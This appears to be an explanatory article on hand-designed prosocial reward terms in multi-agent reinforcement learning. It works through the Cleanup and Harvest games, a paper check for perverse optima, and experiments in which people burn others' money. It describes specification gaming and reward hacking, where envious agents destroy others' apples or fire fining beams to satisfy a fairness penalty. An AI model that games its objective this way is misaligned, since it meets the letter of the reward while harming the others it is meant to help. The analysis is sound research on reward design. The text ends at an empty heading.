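# Perverse optima of hand-designed prosocial reward terms

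## What prosocial reward terms are and the games they are tested in

A prosocial reward term is a quantity that a designer adds to a learning agent's reward so that the agent will take others into account. The term does not always have that effect. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) placed two agents in separate rooms, gave one twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer one a button that removed the richer agent's uncollected apples. Agents penalized for being behind pressed the button, although they gained no apples by doing so.

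Prosocial reward terms are used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At each step, an agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Over many episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. Each agent has its own policy and its own reward, but its reward also depends on what the other agents do, and they are learning too. Behavior that earns a high reward early in training may stop doing so once the other agents adapt to it.

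Extrinsic reward is the payoff that the environment itself gives an agent, such as +1 for an apple. Intrinsic reward is whatever the designer adds on top, and a prosocial term is one kind of it. The algorithm trains the agent on the sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + weight × prosocial term

For a penalty, the term is negative. The weight acts as an exchange rate. At a weight of 0.5, an agent increases its total reward by giving up one apple for anything that raises the term by more than 2. The algorithm uses only the sum, so an agent that earns 3 from apples and 2 from the weighted term counts as equally successful as one that earns 5 from apples. Notation differs between papers. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put one weight on the extrinsic reward and another on their own term. When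 they trained a separate communication channel in one game, the best extrinsic weight they found was zero, so the channel learned from their term alone.

Total reward is a poor measure of how well the group does, because it rises with the prosocial term regardless of how many apples the agents collect. Researchers usually report the collective return instead, which is the sum or average of all agents' payoffs in an episode.

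### Why designers add such terms

In a social dilemma, each individual does better by acting selfishly, yet everyone does worse if all of them do so. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses once between cooperating and defecting. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the problem to games that last many steps, where agents have to learn a course of action in order to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues give conditions for such a game. Members of a group of cooperators must earn more on average than members of a group of defectors, and more than a cooperator whom defectors exploit. Agents must also have a reason to defect, either because exploiting cooperators earns more than joining them (greed) or because cooperating among defectors earns less than defecting with them (fear). In the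 games relevant here, defection also brings reward sooner than cooperation does.

Ordinary learners, trained on their own payoffs, do badly in these games. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to two difficulties. The agents have to learn to cooperate at the same time as one another, and each has to connect a small gain now with damage that appears much later. In the two games described below, Jaques and colleagues report final collective returns of 89 and 485 for ordinary learners, compared with 275 and 750 for Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) found that selfish populations at first punished one another so often that returns were negative. The agents soon learned to stop punishing each other, but not to cooperate.

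An obvious remedy is to give every agent the group's total reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how this can lead to the lazy agent problem. Suppose that two football-playing agents share a reward for goals and that one has become the better scorer. When the weaker one shoots, the result is worse on average, so it learns to stop shooting. It never improves, but it still receives the reward for its partner's goals. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) treats this problem as a failure of credit assignment, the matching of rewards to the actions that earned them. A shared reward also rewards an agent for things its teammates did out of its sight, and these spurious signals get worse as the group grows. Hughes and colleagues add that the agents' individual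 rewards may be private, so that nobody can compute the total.

A shared reward can work, but unreliably. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of games that tests how trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners, includes agents that learned from the group's average payoff. Overall, they did worse than selfish agents, and *Melting Pot 2.0* names lazy agents as one likely reason. In its version of the river-cleaning game, however, they were the only agents to do significantly better than random play. A prosocial term is a compromise between selfish and shared rewards. The agent keeps its own payoff, which responds directly to what it does, and gets an added incentive to take the others into account.

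### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the evidence on prosocial terms comes from two grid-world video games, in the five-agent versions that Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018. In both, each agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects and sees only a 15-by-15-square window.

Cleanup is a public goods game, in which someone must give up reward to supply something that everybody shares. Apples grow in an orchard, and waste keeps appearing in a river some distance away, with probability 0.5 on each step, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at saturation they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that point, so nobody can eat until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward in itself, and while one agent is at the river, the others can take the apples that its work has made possible. Each agent therefore does better by staying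 in the orchard as long as someone else cleans, but if they all stay, none of them gets any apples.

A designer who wanted to reward considerate behaviour in Cleanup could not simply reward cleaning, because more cleaning does not always help the group. In the large ten-player version used in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), the group's reward is highest with an intermediate number of cleaners. With fewer, the orchard produces too little fruit, and with more, the extra effort takes away more reward than it adds. In one *Melting Pot 2.0* scenario, three newcomers join four residents who clean unconditionally and seldom eat, and the newcomers raise the group's welfare most by only eating.

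Harvest is a commons game, in which each individual is tempted to deplete a shared stock. Apples grow back only near other apples. On each step, the chance that a new apple appears in an empty spot is 0.05 if there are three or more apples within two squares of it, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one and 0 if there are none. The average wait is therefore 20 steps in a dense patch and 200 beside a lone apple, in an episode of 1,000 steps. An area stripped of apples stays bare. A lone agent would have no reason to eat the last apple of a patch, except near the end of the episode, but when other agents are present, one of them may eat any apple it leaves. Harvest thus requires agents to hold back, whereas Cleanup requires them to do something for the group, so a term that helps in one game may not help in the other.

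Hughes and colleagues tested experimentally whether both games are dilemmas. In Harvest, they forced some agents to cooperate by stopping them from gathering where apples were sparse. In Cleanup, they forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward, itself a prosocial term, to encourage them to cooperate. They then plotted what an agent would earn by cooperating or by defecting, for each number of cooperators among the others. The plots showed that both games meet the conditions for a sequential social dilemma.

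Later versions change the details, so their scores are not comparable with the originals. McKee and colleagues use HarvestPatch, in which apples grow in separate clumps and a clump dies for good when its last apple is eaten. Eating the last apple is therefore an easily identified selfish act. Apples regrow more slowly in the Harvest games in *Melting Pot 2.0*, where the chance of regrowth per step is at most 0.025 and falls to 0.001 when only one apple is nearby.

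Both of the 2018 games also give every agent a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. In the rules of Hughes and colleagues a miss is free, while Jaques and colleagues describe the 1 as a penalty for firing. No agent receives the fine, so each hit lowers the collective return by the equivalent of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues included the beam because costly punishment matters so much in human dilemmas of this kind, where people who contribute will pay to make free-riding unprofitable. The beam is also an agent's most direct way to reduce another agent's reward.

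Other versions temporarily remove the target from the game instead. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game of the 2017 paper, two hits remove a player for a set time. The seven-player Clean Up of *Melting Pot 2.0* removes the target for 50 steps, and *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses the same form. The HarvestPatch of *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) also removes the target for 50 steps, and neither player loses any reward directly. Gallego combines removal with a reward penalty. Firing the beam subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, and can remove the target for 25 steps. Cleaning also subtracts 1 from the cleaner's reward.

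Whether the beam fines its target or puts it in time-out matters when testing a prosocial term. A fine immediately changes the target's payoff and any comparison that includes it. A time-out changes the payoff only through the apples the target fails to collect. In a commons, a time-out may even help the other agents, because having one fewer harvester reduces pressure on the stock. An agent's use of the beam in one version is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in another.

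Cleanup is still used as a test. Gallego had large language models write the agents' policies as program code. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first attempts gave the group a negative return on average, and three rounds of revision, with only the average reward as feedback, raised that return above zero.

### The families of terms, and how an agent can game them

Inequity aversion penalises an agent for gaps between its own payoff and others'. Hughes and colleagues adapted it from an economic model that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. The penalty for being behind is called envy and the penalty for being ahead is called guilt, though these names for parts of the formula don't imply feelings. Altruistic rewards give an agent a share in others' payoffs. A target-share reward, such as the social value orientation of McKee and colleagues, penalises an agent for straying from a set ratio between the others'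 average payoff and its own. An influence reward, proposed by Jaques and colleagues, is a bonus for how much an agent's action changes the probabilities of another agent's actions.

The families differ in what the designer must be able to measure. Inequity aversion and reward sharing need access to everyone's payoffs. An influence reward does not, and in its most independent form each agent predicts the others' behaviour from their visible actions. The families also differ in how closely they match what the designer presumably cares about, which is that others fare better. A share in others' payoffs is fairly close. A gap, a ratio or a shift in someone's behaviour is a proxy that can move in the desired direction without anyone faring better.

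This is a case of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without bringing about the intended result (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). Their example is a student who is rewarded for good homework and gets good marks by copying a classmate's, without learning anything. When the objective is a prosocial term, a perverse optimum is a way to score well on the term that leaves the others no better off, or worse off. Pressing the button in the apple experiment is one, because removing the richer agent's apples narrows the gap just as giving apples to the poorer agent would.

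Whether such behaviour counts as gaming depends on the designer's goal. Hughes and colleagues built the button game to see whether their agents would reproduce the aversion to inequality that people show in laboratory experiments, so the pressed button was a success for them. It would be a failure for someone who added the same penalty to make an agent considerate. An envious agent with no button or beam also has fewer ways to make a richer agent poorer, so a reward term can pass a test in a harmless environment and still misfire elsewhere.

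## Checking on paper what a term rewards

Many perverse optima are visible before any training, because the total reward is a formula, and algebra shows which changes in other agents' payoffs raise it. The check has five steps:

1. Write one agent's total reward as a function of every agent's payoff, its own included.
2. Lower one other agent's payoff a little, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the total reward rises or falls. This is the sign test. If the total reward rises, the agent profits from the other's loss.
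3. Lower the agent's own payoff in the same way. If the total reward rises, the agent profits from burning what it has.
4. Set what a harmful move earns through the term against what it costs the agent that makes it.
5. List the harmful moves that the environment allows, with the cost and the damage of each.

### Three levels of perverse optimum

Researchers have tried to define exactly when an objective fails through reward hacking, which is specification gaming by an agent trained on a flawed reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) distinguish the proxy reward that the agent trains on from the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Only trivial cases meet that standard once policies may choose actions at random. In *Correlated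 Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition is too restrictive, and that a definition should cover only proxies that were reasonable before training and set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their solution as an inequality, in which a reasonable proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than some reference policy.

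For a prosocial term, one can treat the others' payoffs as the true reward and the policy the agent would have followed without the term as the reference policy. A perverse optimum can then exist at three levels.

A perverse optimum of the term alone is an outcome that gives the term its highest possible value although no other agent earns more than under the reference policy. For example, two agents might have payoffs of 4 and 10, with a penalty on the gap between them. The penalty falls to zero at (10, 10), but also at (4, 4) and (0, 0).

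The total reward also depends on the term's weight and the agent's own losses. A perverse optimum at a given weight is a policy that maximises the agent's total reward, given how the others behave, and leaves none of them better off than the reference policy would. Getting from (4, 10) to (4, 4) may lose the agent more apples than the weighted term returns, or a helpful policy may earn a higher total reward. A perverse optimum of the term may therefore be harmless at a small weight but maximise the total reward at a large one.

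At the level of training, a perverse optimum is a policy that the algorithm settles on and that scores better on the term than the reference policy without benefiting any other agent. Only an experiment can establish this, because algebra can only analyse the term and the total reward. Training may never discover a harmful behaviour that would raise the reward, and it may settle on a policy that maximises nothing. The button presses that Hughes and colleagues recorded are evidence at this level.

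This definition is strict because it requires that no other agent gains. It doesn't cover a policy that takes ten apples from one agent and gives one of them to another, so a designer who cares about the group's total should also check the others' average payoff.

### The sign test on the Fehr–Schmidt utility

The standard formula for inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They proposed it to explain why people in laboratory games sometimes share, sometimes punish and sometimes act selfishly. For an agent i in a group of N:

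Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the agent's own payoff, and both sums run over the other agents j. The first sum adds up the gaps to everyone ahead, weighted by α for envy, and the second adds up the gaps to everyone behind, weighted by β for guilt. Dividing by N−1 keeps the relative importance of inequality the same in groups of different sizes. Hughes and colleagues use the same expression as a reward, with smoothed rewards in place of payoffs when a game lasts many steps.

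The results below follow from this formula, except where a sentence reports an experiment. If an agent who is ahead of agent i loses 1 without falling behind, one gap in the envy sum shrinks by 1 and Uᵢ rises by α/(N−1). If an agent who is already behind loses 1, a gap in the guilt sum grows by 1 and Uᵢ falls by β/(N−1). The utility therefore fails the sign test whenever α is positive and somebody is ahead, and passes only with respect to those who are behind.

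The two weights can be very unequal. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If a five-agent game used both values at once, an agent's total reward would rise by 1.25 for each unit a richer agent lost and fall by 0.0125 for each unit a poorer agent lost.

For two players, the failure is easier to see in the notation of a later model by Charness and Rabin, as given in *48 Distribution*, an online chapter on behavioural economics. An agent's utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs. The weight on the other's payoff is ρ when the agent is ahead and σ when it is behind, and the rest of the weight is on the agent's own payoff. Rearranging the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives ρ = β and σ = −α. An agent that is behind therefore puts a negative weight of −α on the other's payoff and a weight of 1 + α on its own.

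*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) builds these signs directly into one of its training methods. Each agent scores how well every agent's recent steps went and combines the scores to update its policy. It weights the score of an agent who is behind by β/(N−1) and the score of an agent who is ahead by −α/(N−1), which are the slopes from the sign test.

The test of the agent's own payoff concerns β. One more apple adds 1 to Uᵢ directly, narrows the gaps to those ahead and widens the gaps to those behind. The net effect is

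1 + α × (share of the others who are ahead) − β × (share of the others who are behind)

For an agent ahead of everyone, this comes to 1 − β. If β is above 1, the agent gains by destroying its own apples, even though nobody else receives them. Fehr and Schmidt exclude such values because they find it very implausible that a person would throw away a dollar to reduce their advantage. They also require β to be at most α, since people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead.

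Guilt is supposed to make an agent give, but giving raises the agent's total reward, including the guilt term, only if β is large enough. With two players, a gift of 1 takes 1 from the giver and shrinks the gap by 2, so β must exceed 0.5. In a larger group, an agent ahead of everyone who gives 1 to a single other agent shrinks that gap by 2 and each of the other gaps by 1, so β must exceed (N−1)/N. With five agents, β must therefore lie between 0.8 and 1 for giving an apple away to raise total reward but burning one not to. Actions that create several apples for others and lose the agent little, such as cleaning the river, raise its total reward at much lower values of β.

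Fehr and Schmidt see no justification for an upper bound on α. That is reasonable in a model of people, because some people give up a lot to hurt a richer opponent. But an agent's designer chooses α, and nothing in the original model indicates when the value is too large.

Trained agents do not always behave as the slopes predict. An agent that is behind everyone has a slope of 1 + α on its own payoff, which should give it a stronger incentive to collect apples than a selfish agent has. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained ten inequity-averse agents in a version of Harvest where an apple was worth 1.5 to half of them and 0.5 to the rest. The low-reward agents stopped moving, which Demir and colleagues attribute to the heavy penalty for being behind. The static formula does not predict this, so a term that passes the check on paper can still fail in training.

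### The price of harm

A failed sign test shows that harm earns something. Whether it earns enough depends on what the harmful move costs. Consider two players, one of whom is behind and can pay c to destroy d of the other's payoff, where d is larger than c. If the other player is still ahead or level afterwards, the gap has shrunk by d − c. The agent loses c directly and gains α(d − c) through the envy term, so the move pays when

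α > c/(d − c)

Fehr and Schmidt state the same condition in a different form. A player who is behind will give up one dollar if doing so costs the opponent more than (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 1.25 dollars at α = 4.

Suppose the payoffs are (4, 10), α = 0.5, and the poorer agent can give up 1 apple to destroy 4 of the other agent's. Because α is above the threshold of 1/3, the move should raise the poorer agent's utility. That utility is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 before the move. Afterwards the payoffs are (3, 6) and it is 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Both agents have fewer apples, and the total payoff has fallen from 14 to 9.

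The cost c has to include whatever the agent could have earned in the same time. If it could have used that step to pick an apple, the alternative to harm is (5, 10), which has a utility of 2.5, and picking the apple is better. The true cost is then 2, which raises the threshold to 1. Harm is therefore most attractive to an agent that has nothing else to earn, such as one in a bare patch of Harvest.

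The condition changes if the blow is larger than the gap. Damage beyond the gap brings the attacker no further gain and puts it ahead, where guilt applies. Without a guilt term, a hit that takes c from the attacker and closes a gap of g raises the attacker's utility when α exceeds c/g. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest takes 1 from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits, so it overshoots most gaps. Suppose two agents have payoffs of 9 and 10, with weights α = 5 and β = 0.05. The poorer agent's utility is 9 − 5 × 1 = 4. If it fines the other, the payoffs become (8, −40) and its utility rises to 8 − 0.05 × 48 = 5.6. Being one apple behind is enough to make the fine worthwhile, even though it lowers the pair's combined payoff by 51. A β above about 0.083 would have prevented this hit, because closing the gap gains the agent 5, the fine takes away 1, and guilt over the new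 lead of 48 would take away more than the remaining 4. This calculation treats the game as a single round. In a game over time, the penalty recurs on every step, so the same weights can have a larger effect.

In bigger groups, harm is more expensive relative to what it earns. The attacker compares itself with all the others, so one victim's loss counts only for 1/(N−1), while its own loss worsens its position against everyone ahead of it. For an agent that is behind all the others and leaves them ahead, the move pays when

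d/c > (N−1)(1 + α)/α

At α = 0.5, the damage must be more than 3 times the cost with two players and more than 12 times with five. Fehr and Schmidt derive the same bound for a player who punishes alone in a public goods game. The beam's ratio of 50 to 1 is well above this bound. With five agents, any α above about 0.087 is enough, provided the target was far enough ahead to stay ahead after the damage.

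The same inequality can be tested on people in the ultimatum game, in which a responder can only accept or reject a proposed split. Rejecting a share s of the money costs the responder s and destroys the proposer's 1 − s. Under the formula, the responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 44% for α = 4. Every experiment that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed included some subjects who rejected offers close to an even split, and on that basis they assume that 10% of people have an α of 4. A designer who copies such values to make an agent behave like a person also makes it willing to give up its own payoff to destroy someone else's.

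Mohamed and colleagues provide a recent example of trained agents that could harm one another with little loss of their own reward. Groups of seven agents played Commons Harvest, which has the same beam. The group trained with inequity aversion on the others' true rewards ended with a mean collective return of −1,935, because its agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. A second group estimated the others' rewards from their behaviour, and tuning had given it a weaker envy penalty. It kept harvesting, which the paper attributes to its having little reason to fire. The groups differed in more than the penalty's weight, so the comparison is consistent with the price inequality but doesn't test it in isolation.

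### Harmful moves that the environment allows

An agent with a large α does no damage if it cannot lower anyone's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt show this with a market game in which several proposers each offer a share of a fixed sum to one responder, who takes the highest offer. No proposer can bring about an equal outcome alone, so even very inequity-averse proposers outbid each other as selfish ones would. Fehr and Schmidt then let the responder choose any offer and let the chosen proposer withdraw it, which loses the whole sum. A selfish or altruistic proposer would never withdraw, but an inequity-averse one may do so if the split is uneven. With two proposers, a split of 20 to 80 in the responder's favour and no guilt term, the chosen proposer prefers to withdraw once α exceeds 2/3. This is a theoretical prediction, which Fehr and Schmidt suggest testing in an experiment.

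Hughes and colleagues found that trained agents' behavior also depended on the available moves. In two of their games, the richer agent has a button. In one, pressing it adds apples to the poorer agent's room at no loss to the richer agent. In the other, it sends the richer agent's remaining apples to the poorer one. Agents with a guilt penalty were more generous, pressing both buttons significantly more often than selfish agents did. In a third game, where the poorer agent's button removes the richer agent's apples, inequity aversion led agents to destroy apples instead. Pressing that button carries no penalty, so on paper it raises the poorer agent's reward for any positive α.

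A useful list includes indirect ways to harm other agents as well as weapons. In Harvest, an agent can fine another or strip the patch that the other depends on. In Cleanup, an agent can stop cleaning. By the price inequality, an envious cleaner that eats few apples could have an incentive to stop, because it loses little when the orchard fails while the agents ahead of it lose a great deal. This is an inference from the formula; Hughes and colleagues did not report it.

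Each entry also needs to list the move's side effects, because the sign test holds everything else fixed, while a real move changes other things too. Removing a harvester from a commons may leave more apples for the rest, and a fine may change how its target behaves afterwards. For small changes, a move's effect on the total reward is the sum, over all agents, of each agent's change in payoff times the slope for that agent.

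### Weighted sums and variance penalties

A plain weighted sum of payoffs passes the sign test. If an agent's total reward is its own payoff plus w times the others' average, that reward falls by w/(N−1) whenever another agent loses 1, regardless of who is ahead. In the example with payoffs (4, 10) and w = 0.5, the agent with 4 lowers its total reward from 9 to 6 if it gives up 1 to destroy 4 of the other's payoff. A baseline in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives each agent the average of all rewards, so an increase of 1 in any agent's payoff raises everyone's reward by 1/N.

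A weighted sum can still reward harm, but only if the agent itself or a third party gains enough from it. The sign test also doesn't cover how the gains are divided. Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents in Clean Up with a reward of this kind. The agents collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest earned nothing for the whole run.

A variance penalty, a seemingly neutral way to discourage inequality, fails the sign test because it rewards harming anyone above the mean. Variance is the average squared distance of the payoffs from their mean. Lowering agent j's payoff by a small amount changes the variance by −(2/N)(xⱼ − mean) times that amount, so the variance falls if xⱼ is above the mean. The penalty rewards even the richest agent for doing this. With payoffs of 10, 8 and 0, lowering the middle agent's payoff by 1 reduces the variance from 18.7 to 17.6. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the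 agent with 10 would lose β/2 by the same act.

Because the distances are squared, harming others becomes worthwhile at lower weights as gaps grow. An agent that gives up 1 to move the payoffs from (4, 10) to (3, 6) cuts the variance from 9 to 2.25, which is worthwhile at any weight above about 0.15. At any positive weight w, an agent also gains by reducing its own payoff once its lead over the mean exceeds N/(2w). Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, an agent never gains by reducing its own payoff if β is below 1, however large its lead.

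The table collects these slopes. All entries are derivations for small changes in payoff, and w is positive.

| Total reward | Another agent who is ahead loses 1 | Another agent who is behind loses 1 | Leading agent loses 1 of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr–Schmidt utility | rises by α/(N−1) | falls by β/(N−1) | rises if β > 1 |
| Own payoff + w × others' average | falls by w/(N−1) | falls by w/(N−1) | falls by 1 |
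| Own payoff − w × variance | rises if that agent is above the mean | rises if that agent is above the mean | rises if its lead over the mean exceeds N/(2w) |
| Own payoff + w × influence | no direct change | no direct change | falls by 1 |

The choice between a sum and a gap penalty also matters when a designer claims that a term copies human preferences. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, found that their subjects cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences. The subjects sometimes punished unfair behaviour, but the results give a designer little reason to think that a gap penalty matches human preferences better than a sum does.

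### Terms that ignore payoffs

An influence reward contains the probabilities of another agent's actions but no payoffs, so the sign test gives zero, which is neither a pass nor a fail. Mohamed and colleagues draw a related distinction between influence and their own method, which estimates how well the other agent is doing.

To test such a term, the designer starts from the input it is computed from, lists the ways an agent could raise the term in the given environment, and notes how each affects the partner's payoff. If a harmful way scores as high as a helpful one, the term has a perverse optimum. Suppose a partner at a fork is equally likely to go left or right. If there are apples on the left, an agent could show them to the partner. If the apples are on the right, it could block the path to them. If either act makes the partner certain to go left, a bonus computed from the probabilities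 alone is the same for both. If each step also reduces the agent's reward and blocking takes fewer steps than showing, blocking earns the higher total reward.

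## Inequity aversion satisfied by lowering others' payoffs

The Fehr–Schmidt utility compares final payoffs, which suits a game played once. In a game with many steps, two agents who do equally well will rarely eat an apple on the same step, so a step-by-step comparison would put each behind whenever the other ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that give progressively less weight to older rewards.

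### Inequity aversion over time

Each agent j has a smoothed reward eⱼ, which changes on every step t:

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is the agent's extrinsic reward on that step, γ is the discount factor that the training algorithm applies to later rewards, and λ is a further decay rate that the designer sets. The total reward on each step is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with smoothed rewards in the two penalties:

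uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N−1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The equation printed by Hughes and colleagues has a wrong subscript in the guilt term. Implementers should use the form above, which Demir and colleagues also give. Every agent sees every player's smoothed reward on every step. This adds a lot of information, since agents otherwise see only a small window of the map, but without it they would have trouble predicting their own penalties.

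A smoothed reward measures recent income rather than wealth. Demir and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.9, so the old value is multiplied by 0.891 on each step and an apple's contribution halves in six steps. An agent that eats many apples early and then stops will soon count as poor.

Smoothing also increases the total penalty for a gap. In the one-shot formula, an extra apple widens a gap by 1, once. In the smoothed version, it widens the gap by 1 on the step when the agent eats it, by 0.891 on the next step, and so on. With the decay above, and with later penalties discounted, these amounts add up to about 8.5. An extra apple is therefore worth 1 − 8.5β to an agent that stays ahead of everyone, instead of 1 − β. The agent does better to leave the apple once β exceeds about 0.12, compared with 1 in the one-shot formula. The envy penalty grows by the same factor, so a designer can't take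 weights from one-shot experiments on people without allowing for the decay.

Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an early warning system, because in these games a payoff gap opens at once while the damage from selfish play appears late. When they delayed the recurring penalty, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. Without the delay, groups of five guilty agents in Cleanup found solutions in which two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Guilty agents can reduce the payoff gap constructively in that game, because cleaning produces apples for the agents who are behind. The method worked only when most of the group had the guilt term, since selfish partners can easily exploit a guilty agent.

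Hughes and colleagues also give an algebraic argument for guilt, but it is weaker than their experiment. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d per step and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. In a large group where a share s of the agents cooperate, guilt reduces a defector's reward by βs(d − c), where β is the guilt weight, so cooperating gives the higher reward only if βs is above 1. They require only a positive β, but it must be above 1 even if everyone else cooperates. A leading agent also gains by burning its own apples when β is above 1. Smoothing lowers both thresholds together.

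### The button games

The three button games of Hughes and colleagues differ in how many apples each room starts with and in what the button does. The two agents can affect each other only through the button, and an episode ends when no apples remain.

| Game | Apples at the start | Effect of the button | Agents that pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | Left agent sends all its uncollected apples to the right room | Guilty |
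| Give apples | Twice as many in the left room | Left agent adds apples to the right room and keeps its own | Guilty |
| Take apples | Twice as many in the left room | Right agent removes all uncollected apples from the left room | Envious |

Pressing a button never gives the agent pressing it any apples, and selfish agents did not press the buttons. Guilty agents pressed the button in Dictate apples even though this could only reduce their own extrinsic reward.

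The incentive to press the button in Take apples can be large. Suppose the rooms hold 20 and 10 apples and each agent eats one per step. The smoothed rewards are equal for ten steps, so there is no envy penalty. Then the poorer agent runs out, and the gap in smoothed rewards grows to 6.3 over the ten steps the richer agent takes to finish. With α = 5 and the decay that Demir and colleagues used, the poorer agent's penalties add up to about 200, twenty times the reward it got from its apples. It can avoid nearly all of this penalty by pressing the button as soon as its room is empty. More apples for the poorer agent would also close the gap, but the game gives it no way to get them.

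Hughes and colleagues considered the presses a success because their research programme looks for the individual tendencies that help people cooperate and tries to build them into agents. They compare the agents' behaviour with the dictator game, in which a person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish person would give nothing, but most subjects offer between 10% and 50%. By that standard, the guilty agents behaved much as people do.

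However, the dictator game only provides evidence about giving. Evidence on whether Take apples also has a human parallel has to come from experiments in which people could destroy one another's money.

### People who pay to make others poorer

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, ran such an experiment with 116 subjects, most of them students, in groups of four. The subjects first bet money over ten rounds. Two members of each group, picked by alphabetical order, received larger stakes and then a gift, and everyone knew this. After this stage, the favoured members had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each subject could then pay to "burn" the others' money. Destroying one unit cost them between 0.02 and 0.25 units of their own, depending on the session. The choice was anonymous and final, and nobody could make money from it.

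In the sessions at Warwick University in 1998, 62.5% of the subjects burned other subjects' money. The average subject lost 48.7% of their earnings, and the richest lost the most. The proportion of subjects who burned money did not depend on the price of burning, although the average amount destroyed fell from 940 units at the lower prices to 525 at the highest. Disadvantaged subjects burned gifts more than winnings from bets, while advantaged subjects did the reverse.

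Some of this burning may have been retaliation in advance, by people who expected others to burn them. Burning could also cost nothing, because the experimenters raised any negative balance to zero, so a subject who expected to lose everything had nothing to save. Zizzo and Oswald found no sign of this second effect, since burners and non-burners went bankrupt at almost the same rate. The experiment in *Fear the evil eye* removed the reason to retaliate in advance by putting only one randomly chosen person's decision into effect. Almost 50% of the subjects still burned, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings. These lower figures suggest that expectations explain some, but not all, of the original result.

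Dawes, Fowler and colleagues, in *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), removed another possible motive, the desire to punish free-riding. In most games with punishment, the people who earn the most also contributed the least, so an observer can't tell whether others punish them for free-riding or for being rich. Dawes and colleagues had a computer randomly assign incomes to 120 students, in groups of four that changed after each of five rounds. Each student saw the group's incomes and could pay 1 unit for a token that either took 3 units from another member or gave them 3.

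During the experiment, 68% of the students reduced someone's income at least once and 74% raised someone's. Above-average earners received 71% of the negative tokens, and below-average earners received 62% of the positive ones. For each unit of income above the rest of the group's average, a student lost about three quarters of a unit to the others. This pattern did not fade with experience. In a questionnaire, many students said they would feel annoyed or angry at a very high earner, although they knew that incomes were random. These students spent 26% more than the rest on cutting high incomes and 70% more on raising low ones.

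Dawes and colleagues conclude that the Fehr–Schmidt model describes their subjects better than a rival model that doesn't specify whose income people will change. That is a fair conclusion about whom the subjects targeted, but the model predicts less well who paid. Take the poorest member of a group of four, who is behind everyone. Spending 1 unit to remove 3 from a richer member closes one gap by 2 and widens the other two by 1 each. Total envy is unchanged and the poorest member has 1 unit less, so the model predicts that they will never do this, however large α is. Yet the bottom earners spent 96% more on negative tokens than the top earners did. The burning experiment raises a similar problem. By the price condition derived earlier, the poorest member should burn at a price of 0.1 if α is above 0.43, but at 0.25 only if it is above 3. Far fewer people should therefore burn at the higher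 price, but Zizzo and Oswald found no such drop.

The behaviour in Take apples thus has a human counterpart, and Hughes and colleagues have good grounds for calling their agents humanlike in this respect, but the likeness is partial. The students gave about as readily as they took, whereas an agent trained with only the envy term reproduces only the taking. The money burners also cared how the rich had got their money, a factor the formula does not include.

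### The levelling-down objection

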